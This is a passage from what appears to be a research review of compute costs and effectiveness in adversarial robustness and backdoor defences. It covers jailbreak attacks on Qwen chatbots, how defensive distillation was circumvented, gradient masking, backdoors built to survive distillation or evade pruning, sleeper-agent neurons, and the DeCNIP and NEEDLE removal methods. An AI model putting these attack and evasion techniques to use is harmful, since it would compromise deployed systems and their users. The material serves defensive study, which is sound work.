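where s is the slope of the line on a graph with logarithmic axes. With a slope of 1, a defender who doubled the training compute would force the attacker to double theirs. The slope was below 1 at every size in the comparison, which covered spam classifiers from 7.6 million to 6.7 billion parameters. If it were 0.5, for example, doubling the defence would raise the attacker's compute by only 41%. An attacker who also doubled their compute would then succeed more often than before.

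The defender also starts out needing much more compute than the attacker. In plots from an earlier version of the paper by Howe and colleagues, adversarial training used roughly 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻² of pretraining compute, while an attack on one input used about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁶, around ten thousand times less. Gleave (2024), a co-author of the study, called the balance "very offense dominated" in a talk on the early results, *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*, and said that adversarial training would need to become orders of magnitude more efficient.

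The comparison depends on how many inputs are attacked, because the defender trains the model once but the attacker uses compute on each input. At a ratio of ten thousand to one, an attacker who ran GCG separately on more than ten thousand inputs would use more compute than the defender. With a 2% success rate, about 200 of every ten thousand attacks would succeed. But an attacker who needs only one success, or who can reuse a suffix that works on many inputs, uses far less compute.

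As models grew, the defender needed a smaller share of pretraining compute to hold attack success at 2%, and the attacker needed a larger one. The ratio of attacker to defender compute therefore rose with model size. This ratio is the same whether compute is measured in total or as a share of pretraining, since both sides are divided by the same number. Howe and colleagues conclude that if this trend continues, attacking a sufficiently large model could eventually take more compute than defending it.

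That is a long extrapolation, given the size of the gap. The slope was also worse for the defender when the attacker used a method that was not part of training. Larger models are also more valuable targets, which Gleave thinks roughly cancels out the extra difficulty of attacking them. However, Howe and colleagues used GCG to generate their training examples, and they suggest that latent attacks, which take far less compute, might improve the slope for defenders.

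### Which attacks become more expensive on larger models

All of these attacks add strings of tokens to a classifier's input. *Risk Under Pressure* compares three kinds of attack on chatbots, using instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models of three sizes without additional adversarial training. The attacks are GCG, PAIR and JailBroken, which picks at random from eight ready-made ways to disguise a harmful request, such as role-play or an encoding that hides the words. The table gives the average compute, in trillions of FLOPs, that an attacker used to reach a 50% success rate.

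| Attack | 0.5B | 3B | 7B | Increase from 0.5B to 7B | Success within ten steps, 0.5B and 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20.0 | 173.7 | 399.7 | 20 times | 99% and 73% |
| PAIR | 15.5 | 33.9 | 38.9 | 2.5 times | 99% and 97% |
| JailBroken | 8.2 | 13.4 | 22.8 | 2.8 times | 99% and 94% |

The GCG attack needed 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, while the two attacks that use ordinary language needed less than three times as much. Most of GCG's increase comes from model size. The largest model has about 15 times as many parameters, and GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, so each step takes about 15 times the compute. The rest reflects the larger model's greater resistance to the attack.

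The increases for PAIR and JailBroken look smaller partly because the paper's compute totals include helper models that stay the same size as the target grows. Both totals include an 8-billion-parameter judge that checks whether each answer is harmful, and PAIR's also includes a 7-billion-parameter model that rewrites the prompts. The attacks' success rates are not affected by how compute is counted, and they lead to a similar conclusion. After ten steps, GCG succeeded less often against the largest model than against the smallest, but the other two attacks succeeded almost as often against the largest as against the smallest.

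An attacker can also avoid the extra compute needed to attack a large model by preparing the attack on a small one. *Risk Under Pressure* optimised GCG suffixes on the 0.5-billion-parameter model and used them against Qwen3 8B, a newer and much larger model. The suffixes succeeded 15% of the time, and more optimisation did not raise this rate much.

Safety training can make one attack harder and another easier. The same paper tested a version of Qwen3 4B trained with reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts written in ordinary language. PAIR's success rate within ten steps fell from 98% to 75%, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only PAIR would have concluded that the training made the model safer.

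## Does distillation protect a model or clean it?

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced distillation in 2015 as a way to compress a large network, the teacher, into a smaller one, the student. Security researchers soon tried it as a defence. A student can inherit robustness from an adversarially trained teacher, but distilling an ordinary network does not make it robust. Distillation from a clean teacher can also help remove a backdoor, though a poisoned teacher can pass its backdoor on to the student.

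### Defensive distillation

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, gave the student the same design as the teacher, because they wanted robustness rather than a smaller network. Their method relies on the softmax, the last step of a classifier, which turns the network's raw scores into probabilities. These raw scores are called logits. If the logits are z₁, z₂ and so on, the probability of class i is

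p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T).

T is the *temperature*, which is normally 1. For the same logits, a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Defensive distillation has four steps:

1. Train the teacher on the ordinary labels with a high temperature, such as 100.
2. Run the teacher on the training images at that temperature and record its probabilities, known as soft labels.
3. Train the student on the soft labels at the same temperature.
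4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the student.

A soft label carries more information than an ordinary one. For a badly written 7, the teacher might give a 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 1. Papernot and colleagues expected this information to keep the student from fitting its training images too closely, so that small changes to an input would affect its output less.

They tested the method with an attack that changes a few pixel values by a large amount and stops if 112 changes do not produce a chosen wrong class. The table shows how often the attack succeeded in 900 attempts on MNIST (handwritten digits) and on CIFAR-10.

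| Training | Attack success, digits | Attack success, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 95.89% | 87.89% |
| Distillation, T = 1 | 91% | 92.78% |
| Distillation, T = 5 | 24.67% | 67% |
| Distillation, T = 20 | 1.34% | 18.23% |
| Distillation, T = 100 | 0.45% | 5.11% |

Clean accuracy changed by less than 1.4 points at every temperature. Papernot and colleagues described the training overhead as very small, but the developer has to train two networks of the same size. That takes about twice the compute of ordinary training at any parameter count, while ten-step PGD training takes 7.7 times as much as ordinary training.

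### Why the attacks stopped working

Suppose an ordinary network gives three classes the logits 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. At a temperature of 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. The gradient of the loss with respect to each logit is the probability minus the true label, which gives −0.133, 0.117 and 0.016. An attacker can trace these values back to the pixels to find which changes would raise the loss.

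A student trained at a temperature of 100 needs logits of 500, 300 and 100 to produce the same probabilities. When the developer resets the temperature to 1, the second class's probability becomes e⁻²⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁸⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores a zero and rounds the probability of the correct class to exactly 1. All three gradients are then zero, so they give an attacker no direction in which to change the image. But the logits are still in the same order, and a small change to the image may still alter that order.

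Measurements on real networks fit this account. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports that the average total size of the logits was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at a temperature of 100. Papernot and colleagues had found that distillation raised the number of CIFAR-10 test images with an average gradient below 10⁻⁴⁰ from 8 to 7,908, out of 10,000. They took this as a sign that the network had become smoother.

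### How Carlini and Wagner broke the defence

Papernot and colleagues had argued that even an attacker who knew about the defence would have no clear way to exploit that knowledge. In July 2016, Papernot and McDaniel reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also stopped the fast gradient sign method.

That same month, Carlini and Wagner got around it by dividing the logits by T before the softmax. In the example above, this turns 500, 300 and 100 back into 5, 3 and 1, and the gradients return. They also slightly changed how the attack chooses pixels. It then succeeded on 96.4% of digit images, changing about 36 pixels in each. The same attack succeeded 86% of the time on an ordinary network, though they had tuned it for the distilled one.

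A month later, in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), they introduced an attack that avoids the softmax altogether. To make the network choose a wrong class t, it searches for the change δ that minimises

‖δ‖² + c · max( max over i ≠ t of z_i − z_t, 0 ),

where the logits z are those for the altered image x + δ. The first part keeps the change small. The second is positive until class t has the highest logit, and the constant c sets the balance between the two. If t is the second class in the example, the gap is 500 − 300 = 200. The gradient of this gap is 1 for the first logit and −1 for the second, however large the logits are, so it cannot vanish in the softmax.

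This attack succeeded on every image tried, for both digits and CIFAR-10. Distillation made the necessary changes somewhat larger. On CIFAR-10, their average length rose from 0.33 to 0.60, but spread over a whole image, that is still a typical change of less than 3 colour steps out of 255. Carlini and Wagner also fooled the distilled network with adversarial examples built on an undefended one, a method that requires no gradients from the distilled network.

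Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work again, and Carlini and Wagner could not explain why. This failure does little to protect the model, because an attacker can use a different method that does work.

### Gradient masking and adaptive attacks

Defensive distillation is an example of *gradient masking*, in which a defence leaves attackers without useful gradients but does not remove the adversarial examples. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Its attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially, while PGD training, which does not rely on masking, withstood them.

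The seven defences hid their gradients in different ways, and Athalye and colleagues countered each way differently. When a defence contained a step with no usable gradient, such as rounding, they ran that step as normal but replaced it with a smooth approximation on the backward pass. When a defence was random, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For defences with long chains of computation, where gradients vanish or explode, they rewrote the problem in terms of other variables. An attack designed around a particular defence in this way is called an *adaptive attack*.

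They also listed signs that a defence may be masking gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step one.
- An attack that makes no use of gradients succeeds more often than one that has full access to them.
- Random search finds adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack misses.
- Some attacks still fail when there is no limit on how much the image can change.

The last sign is especially telling, because an attacker with no limit could replace the whole image.

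By 2020, most researchers who proposed a defence also tried to attack it adaptively, but their attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented thirteen published defences that had already been tested this way. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. A good score against a fixed suite such as AutoAttack is therefore weaker evidence for a new kind of defence than for plain adversarial training, which attackers have studied for years.

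### Passing robustness from teacher to student

Distillation became more useful once researchers started with a robust teacher. The robustness comes from adversarial training, and distillation is an efficient way to transfer it to the student, according to the research summarised in *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026).

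Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, attack the student during training and teach it to respond to the attacked image as the teacher responds to the clean one. If f_t is the teacher and f_s the student, the student's weights θ minimise the average of

KL( f_t(x) ‖ f_s(x + δ; θ) ),

where PGD chooses δ to make the student wrong. Their students were more robust than adversarially trained networks of the same design.

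Goldblum and colleagues also found that students trained only on clean images could gain much of a teacher's robustness, which would avoid the attack steps. But *How and When Adversarial Robustness Transfers in Knowledge Distillation?* (2021) found that standard distillation does not preserve robustness unless the student is also trained to match the teacher's input gradients. Training on clean images alone is therefore not a reliable way to transfer robustness.

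The student's robustness depends heavily on the choice of teacher, and the most robust teacher can be a bad choice. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2025) tested 15 networks from RobustBench as teachers for an 18-layer student with about 11 million parameters. The table shows results for six of these teachers with RSLAD, a method in which both the attack and the training compare the student's output with the teacher's output on the clean image. Robust accuracy is for CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, with changes of up to 8/255.

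| Teacher's parameters | Teacher's robust accuracy | Student's robust accuracy | Attacks on the student that also affect the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 366 million | 73.7% | 44.1% | 20% |
| 79 million | 71.6% | 47.6% | 38% |
| 36 million | 67.7% | 49.1% | 54% |
| 267 million | 64.2% | 50.9% | 68% |
| 36 million | 63.4% | 41.1% | 15% |
| 46 million | 56.9% | 52.2% | 98% |

The 366-million-parameter teacher, from Bartoldson and colleagues, holds the RobustBench record. Its student did worse than the 46.5% reached by a model trained with TRADES and no teacher. The best student came from a teacher 17 points less robust than the record holder.

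Lee and Chung attribute such failures to overconfident teachers. Earlier researchers had blamed the difference in size between teacher and student, but that cannot be the whole explanation, because the two teachers with 36 million parameters have the same design and their students differ by 8 points. The poor teachers remained almost certain of their answers even on images altered to fool the student, so their soft labels contained little more information than the ordinary labels, and the students overfitted. With the record holder as teacher, the student's robust accuracy on test images fell 5.4 points from its peak by the end of training, compared with 0.15 points with the 46-million-parameter teacher.

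*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) supports this explanation with a proof for two-layer networks. If a teacher gives confident labels for examples that the student cannot learn, the student memorises noise, which eventually overwhelms what it has learned about robustness. An uncertain teacher prevents this, so a teacher's uncertainty on such examples is a better guide to how well it will teach robustness than its robust accuracy is.

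Lee and Chung's own method gives more weight to images on which the teacher is uncertain. With the record holder as teacher, it raised the student to 50.3%, compared with 44.9% for the best earlier method. But an earlier method with the 46-million-parameter teacher reached 53.5%, so choosing a suitable teacher helped more than the new weighting.

The gain over training without a teacher is probably closer to 3 points than 7. The 53.5% result is 7 points above Lee and Chung's TRADES result, but Pan and Yao got 50.5% without a teacher, using an 18-layer network with PGD training and weight averaging. The set-ups differ, so this comparison is approximate.

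Newer work continues to change what the teacher contributes. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, search for two altered versions of each image, one that fools the student and one that the teacher handles at least as well as the original. They report consistent gains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, though the extra search adds compute to every update. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies distillation to certified robustness, which gradient masking cannot inflate because it rests on a mathematical guarantee.

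### Who pays for the robust teacher?

If a forward pass through the student again counts as 1 unit, an ordinary training step takes 3 units and one with a ten-step PGD attack takes 23. A forward pass through the teacher takes r units. RSLAD needs the teacher's output only on the clean image, which adds r. AdaAD's attack searches for the image on which teacher and student disagree most, so each of its ten steps runs forwards and backwards through both networks. This adds 20r for the teacher, and one more pass to produce the labels brings the addition to 21r.

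The table gives compute relative to ordinary training of the student. It estimates r roughly from parameter counts, as 4 for the 46-million-parameter teacher and 33 for the record holder.

| Method | Teacher 4 times the student's size | Teacher 33 times the student's size |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training, no teacher | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| RSLAD, (23 + r)/3 | 9 | 19 |
| AdaAD, (23 + 21r)/3 | 36 | 239 |

The multiplier depends on the teacher's size relative to the student's, so it stays the same if both grow in proportion. If only the teacher grows, the compute AdaAD needs rises quickly. Lee and Chung avoid most of this extra computation by backpropagating through the teacher once per image and using a linear approximation for the remaining steps, which makes the attack nearly four times faster.

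None of these figures includes training the teacher. The record holder trained on 500 million samples, each taking as much compute as 27 forward passes. Lee and Chung's students trained for 200 epochs on 50,000 images, or 10 million samples. Running the teacher once per sample takes less than 0.1% of the compute used to train it, and running it 21 times per sample takes about 1.6%.

Robust distillation therefore seems to need little compute to anyone who can download a suitable teacher, as Lee and Chung did. An organisation whose task has no public robust model must first adversarially train a larger network and then distil it. This can still be worthwhile if it needs many small models, or one that takes little compute to run. It would make little sense for an organisation that could run the teacher itself, since every student in the table is less robust than its teacher.

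### Cleaning a backdoored model with a teacher

To remove a backdoor by distillation, the defender needs a teacher without one, or at least with a weaker one. In *Neural Attention Distillation* (2021), the defender makes this teacher by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect image classifier on a small set of clean images. The original classifier is the student. It trains on the same images with its usual loss, plus a penalty for any difference between the two networks' *attention maps*, which show where in an image a layer responds most strongly. The aim is to weaken the features that respond to the trigger without knowing what the trigger is.

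This takes little compute. Fine-tuning the teacher takes 3 units of compute per image, and distillation takes 4 because the teacher must also process each image. If, for example, the clean set is a twentieth of the original training data and each stage lasts ten epochs, the whole procedure takes about 1.2% of the compute of 100 epochs of ordinary training. Teacher and student have the same number of parameters, so this share does not change with model size.

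The weakness is that the teacher starts out with the same backdoor as the student, so if fine-tuning removes only part of it, the student may learn to match what is left. Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found in *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation* that the method still left a non-negligible attack success rate and lowered clean accuracy. Their alternative also matches the relationships between attention maps. Across six attacks, it reduced attack success by up to 94.85% compared with the original method and raised accuracy by up to 3.23%. These are best-case figures from the developers of a competing method, so the typical improvement may be much smaller.

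In 2024, Shuai Zhao and colleagues proposed *weak-to-strong unlearning* for large language models. The defender fine-tunes a small language model on clean data and uses it to teach the large, poisoned one. The defender trains only low-rank adapters in the large model, both to match the small model's internal features and to perform the task. Since the small model is separate, it need not share the large model's backdoor.

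A small teacher adds little compute. Suppose a student with 8 billion parameters and a teacher with 400 million each train once on the same text. Adapter training takes about 4 FLOPs per student parameter for each token, because it computes no gradients for the frozen weights. Training the teacher and then running it takes 8 FLOPs per teacher parameter. The total is 3.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOPs per token, of which the teacher accounts for 9%. Ordinary fine-tuning of the student alone takes 4.8 × 10¹⁰.

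If the amount of text stays the same, compute grows in proportion to the student's size (an exponent of 1), but the number of tokens needed to remove a backdoor might also change with that size. A small teacher may be good enough to guide a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, but a general chatbot has many abilities that a small teacher lacks, and training it to match the teacher's features could damage those abilities.

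### Passing on a backdoor

A student learns to copy its teacher on the distillation data. It can learn the teacher's backdoor if some of that data contains the trigger, but is much less likely to if none does. Distilling a suspect model on clean data may therefore remove a backdoor, though this is not guaranteed.

Attackers can design backdoors to survive distillation. *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhou, Ni and colleagues, 2025) cites two such attacks from 2024. Pengzhou Cheng and colleagues built a backdoor that passes from a large language model to a smaller student, even when the student trains on clean data. Shuai Zhao and colleagues used a small poisoned teacher to plant a backdoor in a large student that trains only adapters. The set-up is almost the same as in their weak-to-strong unlearning, except that the teacher is poisoned.

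These attacks matter to companies that distil a downloaded model into a smaller one to save money. If a company doesn't know where the teacher came from, it should test the student for backdoors as carefully as it would test the teacher.

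## Can a backdoor be cut out of a network's weights?

A defender can distil a suspect model, trying to copy its useful behaviour without the backdoor, or prune it, trying to find and remove the parts of the network that produce the backdoor. Pruning works if those parts are few and do little else. Researchers have had good results with image classifiers, but in language models some backdoors seem to be as spread out as the model's ordinary abilities. The most precise methods for language models also need information about the trigger that a defender may not have.

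### Fine-pruning and dormant neurons

Engineers first pruned networks to make them smaller and faster. In 2018, Kang Liu, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg turned pruning into a defence called *fine-pruning*. The defender runs clean inputs through the suspect network and records the average activation of each neuron in one of the last layers, then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, until accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen limit. Fine-tuning on clean data then restores some of the lost accuracy. In the best cases, the attack's success rate fell to zero and clean accuracy dropped by only 0.4 percentage points.

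The method assumes that backdoors sit in dormant neurons. A trained network usually has spare neurons that hardly respond to ordinary inputs. Poisoned training teaches the network to react to a pattern that ordinary inputs don't contain, and the spare neurons can learn this without disturbing the main task. They then stay mostly inactive on clean data and activate when the trigger appears.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg also showed how an attacker could defeat pruning. The attacker trains a clean network, prunes its dormant neurons, and plants the backdoor in the smaller network that remains, where it must share neurons with the ordinary task. The attacker then puts the dormant neurons back, with their biases lowered so that they stay dormant. A defender who prunes the least active neurons removes only the ones the attacker put back. Fine-pruning therefore includes a second step, training on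 clean data, which changes the neurons that carry the backdoor because the ordinary task uses them too.

Findings from November 2026 are mixed on whether language-model backdoors sit in dormant neurons. Microsoft Research's *Lazare, veni foras* (2026) describes a method of turning an agent model into a sleeper agent. The method uses neurons that rarely activate, according to Pogorelec's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026). Pruning rarely active neurons might remove such a backdoor, but it could also remove neurons that the model needs for rare topics.

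Pruning the neurons that are least active on ordinary text may miss backdoors planted by fine-tuning. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked for the neurons behind planted behaviours by comparing each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in its base version. They conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons learned in pretraining. The neurons behind a backdoor could therefore also be active on ordinary text, in which case pruning would leave them in place.

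A defender who has a trusted copy of the original weights can skip the ranking. Microsoft recommends comparing every checkpoint with the base model it is supposed to come from. Ordinary fine-tuning changes weights broadly, while implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes to a few weight vectors. The comparison takes about one subtraction per weight, which is less compute than processing a single token. It doesn't help if the defender can't get the original or if the original was already poisoned.

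### Looking for sensitive neurons

Dongxian Wu and Yisen Wang proposed *adversarial neuron pruning* in 2021. The method ranks neurons by how sensitive they are to small changes. Wu and Wang found that such changes can make a backdoored classifier output the attacker's target label for clean images. A network without a backdoor is harder to disrupt this way. The defender can therefore activate the backdoor without knowing the trigger.

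The method gives each neuron a mask m between 0 and 1, which multiplies its weights, and looks for the masks that solve

min over m of [ α · L(m) + (1 − α) · max over δ of L(m + δ) ].

L is the loss on clean images, and δ changes each mask by at most ε. This is the min-max problem of adversarial training, except that the attack alters the neurons instead of the image. The full method also changes the neurons' biases. Wu and Wang set α to 0.2 and ε to 0.4, which gives most of the weight to the loss under attack. The masks of sensitive neurons shrink towards zero, and the defender removes the neurons whose masks fall below a threshold. On CIFAR-10, 500 clean images, or 1% of the training set, were enough to remove backdoors with little loss of accuracy.

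In 2022, Runkai Zheng and colleagues proposed *channel-Lipschitz pruning*, which needs no data. A small trigger has to cause a large change inside the network, so some channels must amplify it strongly. A channel's *Lipschitz constant* is the most its output can change per unit change in its input. The largest singular value of the channel's weight matrix gives an upper bound on this constant, computed from the weights alone. The method removes every channel whose bound is more than u standard deviations above the average for its layer.

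Zheng and colleagues used u = 3 for CIFAR-10. If the bounds followed a normal distribution, this cut-off would remove only about one in 740 channels from a clean network. The argument is weaker for triggers that change the whole image, because they need less amplification. An attacker who controls training could also keep the backdoor below the cut-off by penalising large singular values.

### Pruning attention heads

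Defenders can also prune a language model's attention heads, which carry information between tokens and are far fewer than its neurons. Chapagain, Hamdi and Filali Boubrahimi (2025) tested six ways of choosing which heads to remove in *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs*. The title refers to LLMs, but the experiments used only BERT, a text classifier that is small by current standards, on a set of film reviews.

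They tested two backdoors that have no fixed trigger word. One activates on an unusual sentence structure, and the other on text in the style of the Bible or of poetry. Both make the classifier label negative reviews as positive.

In the gradient-based strategy, the defender fine-tunes the suspect model on clean reviews, then scores each head by the size of the loss gradient with respect to its key weights, which help determine which tokens the head attends to. A small gradient means the head matters little for clean reviews. The defender removes the lowest-scoring heads in batches, checks accuracy after each batch, and stops before it falls below 85%. The defender then removes the same heads from the original suspect model and fine-tunes it.

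The other strategies mostly change the score used to choose which heads to remove. Layer-wise pruning removes the heads with the lowest variance, taking 20% of heads in the first layers and up to 80% in the last. Bayesian pruning removes the heads with the least uncertain outputs, and a reinforcement-learning agent chooses between removing low-variance heads and random ones. Another strategy uses the gradient method with an added penalty that pushes weights towards zero, and the last builds several models, each with random heads removed. The table gives the share of negative reviews that the model labelled as positive when the trigger was present.

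| Defence | Syntax trigger | Style trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 41.7% | 35.4% |
| Fine-tuning at a higher learning rate | 33.4% | 28.2% |
| Gradient-based pruning | 31.7% | 30.3% |
| Gradient-based with a sparsity penalty | 33.6% | 31.6% |
| Layer-wise pruning | 37.4% | 33.0% |
| Random pruning with several models | 37.5% | 32.3% |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.5% | 28.1% |
| Bayesian pruning | 37.4% | 29.5% |

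Clean accuracy stayed between 91% and 93% throughout. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, the best strategy cut the error rate by 10 points for the syntax trigger and 7 points for the style trigger. Raising the learning rate did almost as well, falling short by 1.6 and 0.1 points. Those gaps are smaller than the standard deviation between runs with the higher learning rate, which was almost 4 points. The pruning procedure also fine-tunes the model twice, so it takes at least twice as much compute.

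No strategy brought the error rate below 28%. Some of these errors may not come from the backdoor, since a clean classifier would also misclassify some reviews rewritten in biblical style. Even so, the results give little reason to prefer head pruning to fine-tuning with well-chosen settings.

### Are backdoors in language models localised?

Pruning can only separate a backdoor from a model's other abilities if the two depend on different weights. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested this on their benchmark of about 800 backdoored language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They removed 10%, 50% or 90% of each model in five ways: whole attention heads, whole feed-forward layers, the smallest weights in the network, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights.

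None of these choices uses the trigger or even the model's activity, so this tested the premise, not fine-pruning itself. If backdoors are more localised than general abilities, they should break sooner. The table shows results for two kinds of backdoor, one that stops the model from refusing harmful requests and one that makes its answers strongly negative. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, measure how much general ability was left, and random guessing scores about 25%.

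| Pruning | Backdoor | Attack success | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Stops refusals | 21% | 58% |
| Half the heads or feed-forward layers | Stops refusals | 7 to 10% | 43 to 45% |
| Half the individual weights | Stops refusals | 2% | 30% |
| None | Negative answers | 46% | 58% |
| Half the heads or feed-forward layers | Negative answers | 26% | 44% |
| 90% of the model | Negative answers | 61 to 81% | 24% |

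Removing half the heads or feed-forward layers cut the success of the refusal backdoor by a half to two-thirds. The models also lost about 40 to 45% of their MMLU score above chance, so the backdoor degraded only modestly faster than general ability, and no defender would deploy a model this damaged. The backdoor was also weak to begin with. Attack success could fall even if the backdoor were intact, because a damaged model may no longer be able to write a competent answer to a harmful request.

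The negative-answer backdoor lost 43% of its success, about the same proportion as general ability. After the heaviest pruning, it succeeded more often than in the intact model. Hughes and colleagues say that the backdoor persisted and sometimes grew stronger. The increase may instead reflect the scoring, because a language model judged whether each answer was strongly negative, and its judgments of a badly damaged model's output may be unreliable. Either way, pruning did not remove the backdoor before ruining the model.

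### Finding the critical neurons with a stand-in trigger

The pruning methods above look for units that are inactive, sensitive or unimportant on clean data. A defender who has a trigger can make a more direct comparison by running the same prompts with and without it and seeing which neurons respond differently. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) presents a method called DeCNIP, which first searches for a string that can serve as a substitute trigger.

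Like the researchers at Microsoft, Li and colleagues found that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In one backdoored Llama 2 model, the trigger "BadMagic" worked on 70% of harmful requests, and the fragment "gic" alone worked on 32%. They also found that adding a trigger to a harmful prompt shifts its representation in the middle layers away from those of other harmful prompts and towards those of harmless ones. DeCNIP therefore uses a search like GCG to find three tokens that make the model's output on harmful prompts resemble its output on harmless ones.

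It then compares each neuron's average activation on harmful prompts with the stand-in trigger, A_trig, with its average on ordinary harmful and harmless prompts, A_normal. A neuron is critical if either of these holds:

- Both values are positive, A_trig − A_normal is greater than a threshold η, and the relative increase is greater than a second threshold λ.
- The two values have opposite signs and differ by more than η.

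Only the first test applies to the gate, the part of a feed-forward layer that controls how much of each signal passes through. DeCNIP multiplies the weights of the critical neurons, about 0.1% of all neurons, by a small damping factor instead of deleting them. The table shows average attack success across four backdoor attacks with the original triggers. The pruning method in the middle column was designed to compress models.

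| Model | No defence | Compression pruning | DeCNIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B | 82.4% | 20.9% | 10.5% |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 81.1% | 37.0% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 2, 9B | 30.0% | 25.6% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 67.9% | 32.5% | 1.5% |
| Qwen3, 8B | 64.6% | 33.3% | 0.2% |

On average, the models kept 97% of their performance in conversation, coding and general instructions. DeCNIP also cut attack success on a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 from 56.5% to 7.3%. Only the smaller Llama 2 had a weaker result, but this finding covers just one large model.

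These are the best pruning results for language models, but the experimental setup favored the defender. DeCNIP accepts a stand-in trigger only if it succeeds often enough, and Li and colleagues set this threshold at 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a real defender would not know. Li and colleagues also chose η and λ separately for each model to keep the number of damped neurons reasonable. They give the damping factor as 0.01 in their list of settings but 0.1 in their analysis of it, and the difference matters because very small values badly damaged the models.

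The search also covers only one kind of backdoor. All four attacks make the model comply with harmful requests, and DeCNIP looks for strings that have this effect, not for triggers that insert faulty code or change the tone of an answer. All four attacks also came before the defence, so none was designed to avoid it. An attacker who spread the backdoor over many neurons, each changing by less than η, might get past both tests.

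It is also unclear what the stand-in triggers are. Most are garbled strings unrelated to the planted phrase. Hughes and colleagues ran three gradient-based searches on their own backdoored models and found generic jailbreak suffixes but none of the planted triggers. They also report signs that jailbreaks and backdoors suppress refusal in different ways, which makes it harder to explain why damping the neurons found with DeCNIP's strings also disables the original triggers.

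### Removing a direction

At each layer, a language model represents a token as a vector of thousands of numbers. A backdoor spread over many neurons may still correspond to a single direction in that space, one that involves each of those neurons only slightly. NEEDLE, a method from *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, 2026), removes such a direction from the weights without any training.

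NEEDLE requires a known trigger. The defender runs prompts with and without the trigger, averages each group's activations, and takes the difference between the averages. After a small correction and rescaling to length 1, the difference is the backdoor direction b. If W is a matrix that writes a layer's output, replacing it with W − b(bᵀW) stops the layer from writing anything along b.

This simple edit has a side effect, because b overlaps with the directions that the model uses to refuse harmful requests. On one backdoored version of Gemma 3 4B, it raised the share of harmful replies by 14 percentage points. Kim and colleagues therefore compute four refusal directions, the columns of a matrix R, and remove their part from b:

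u = b − R(Rᵀb) and W′ = W − u(bᵀW) / ‖u‖².

The edit meets both goals. The product bᵀu equals ‖u‖², so bᵀW′ = bᵀW − bᵀW = 0, and the layer no longer writes along the backdoor direction. Since u is at right angles to every refusal direction, RᵀW′ = RᵀW, and the layer's output along those directions is unchanged. NEEDLE edits layers 12 to 34 in order. After each edit it recalculates the activations and makes a second small adjustment, because changes in earlier layers also affect the refusal signal in later ones. In the same test, harmful replies rose by 5.8 points instead of 14.

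Across six backdoors, NEEDLE cut average attack success from 99.5% to 1.7% on Gemma and from 99.1% to 5.0% on Qwen3 4B. The models lost less than 1% of their ability on average. Harmful replies rose by 4 points on Gemma. On Qwen, they rose by an average of 1.2 points for five of the backdoors but fell by 28.5 points for the sixth, which made the overall average a fall of 3.7 points.

Results differ widely between types of backdoor, which the averages don't show. The table compares NEEDLE with overwriting, which also uses the known trigger and fine-tunes the model to answer triggered prompts normally. Each figure is the average attack success for two triggers.

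| Backdoor behaviour | Gemma, NEEDLE | Gemma, overwriting | Qwen, NEEDLE | Qwen, overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults the user | 1.8% | 0% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 3.3% | 0.5% | 13.5% | 0.5% |
| Inserts a secret key into code | 0% | 87.8% | 0% | 87.8% |

Overwriting removed the first two backdoors more completely but changed the model's ordinary output much more. NEEDLE had the most trouble with unwanted refusals, which is consistent with the formula. In that case, the backdoor direction b lies mostly within the refusal directions, so u is short and little can be removed safely. If b lay entirely within them, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

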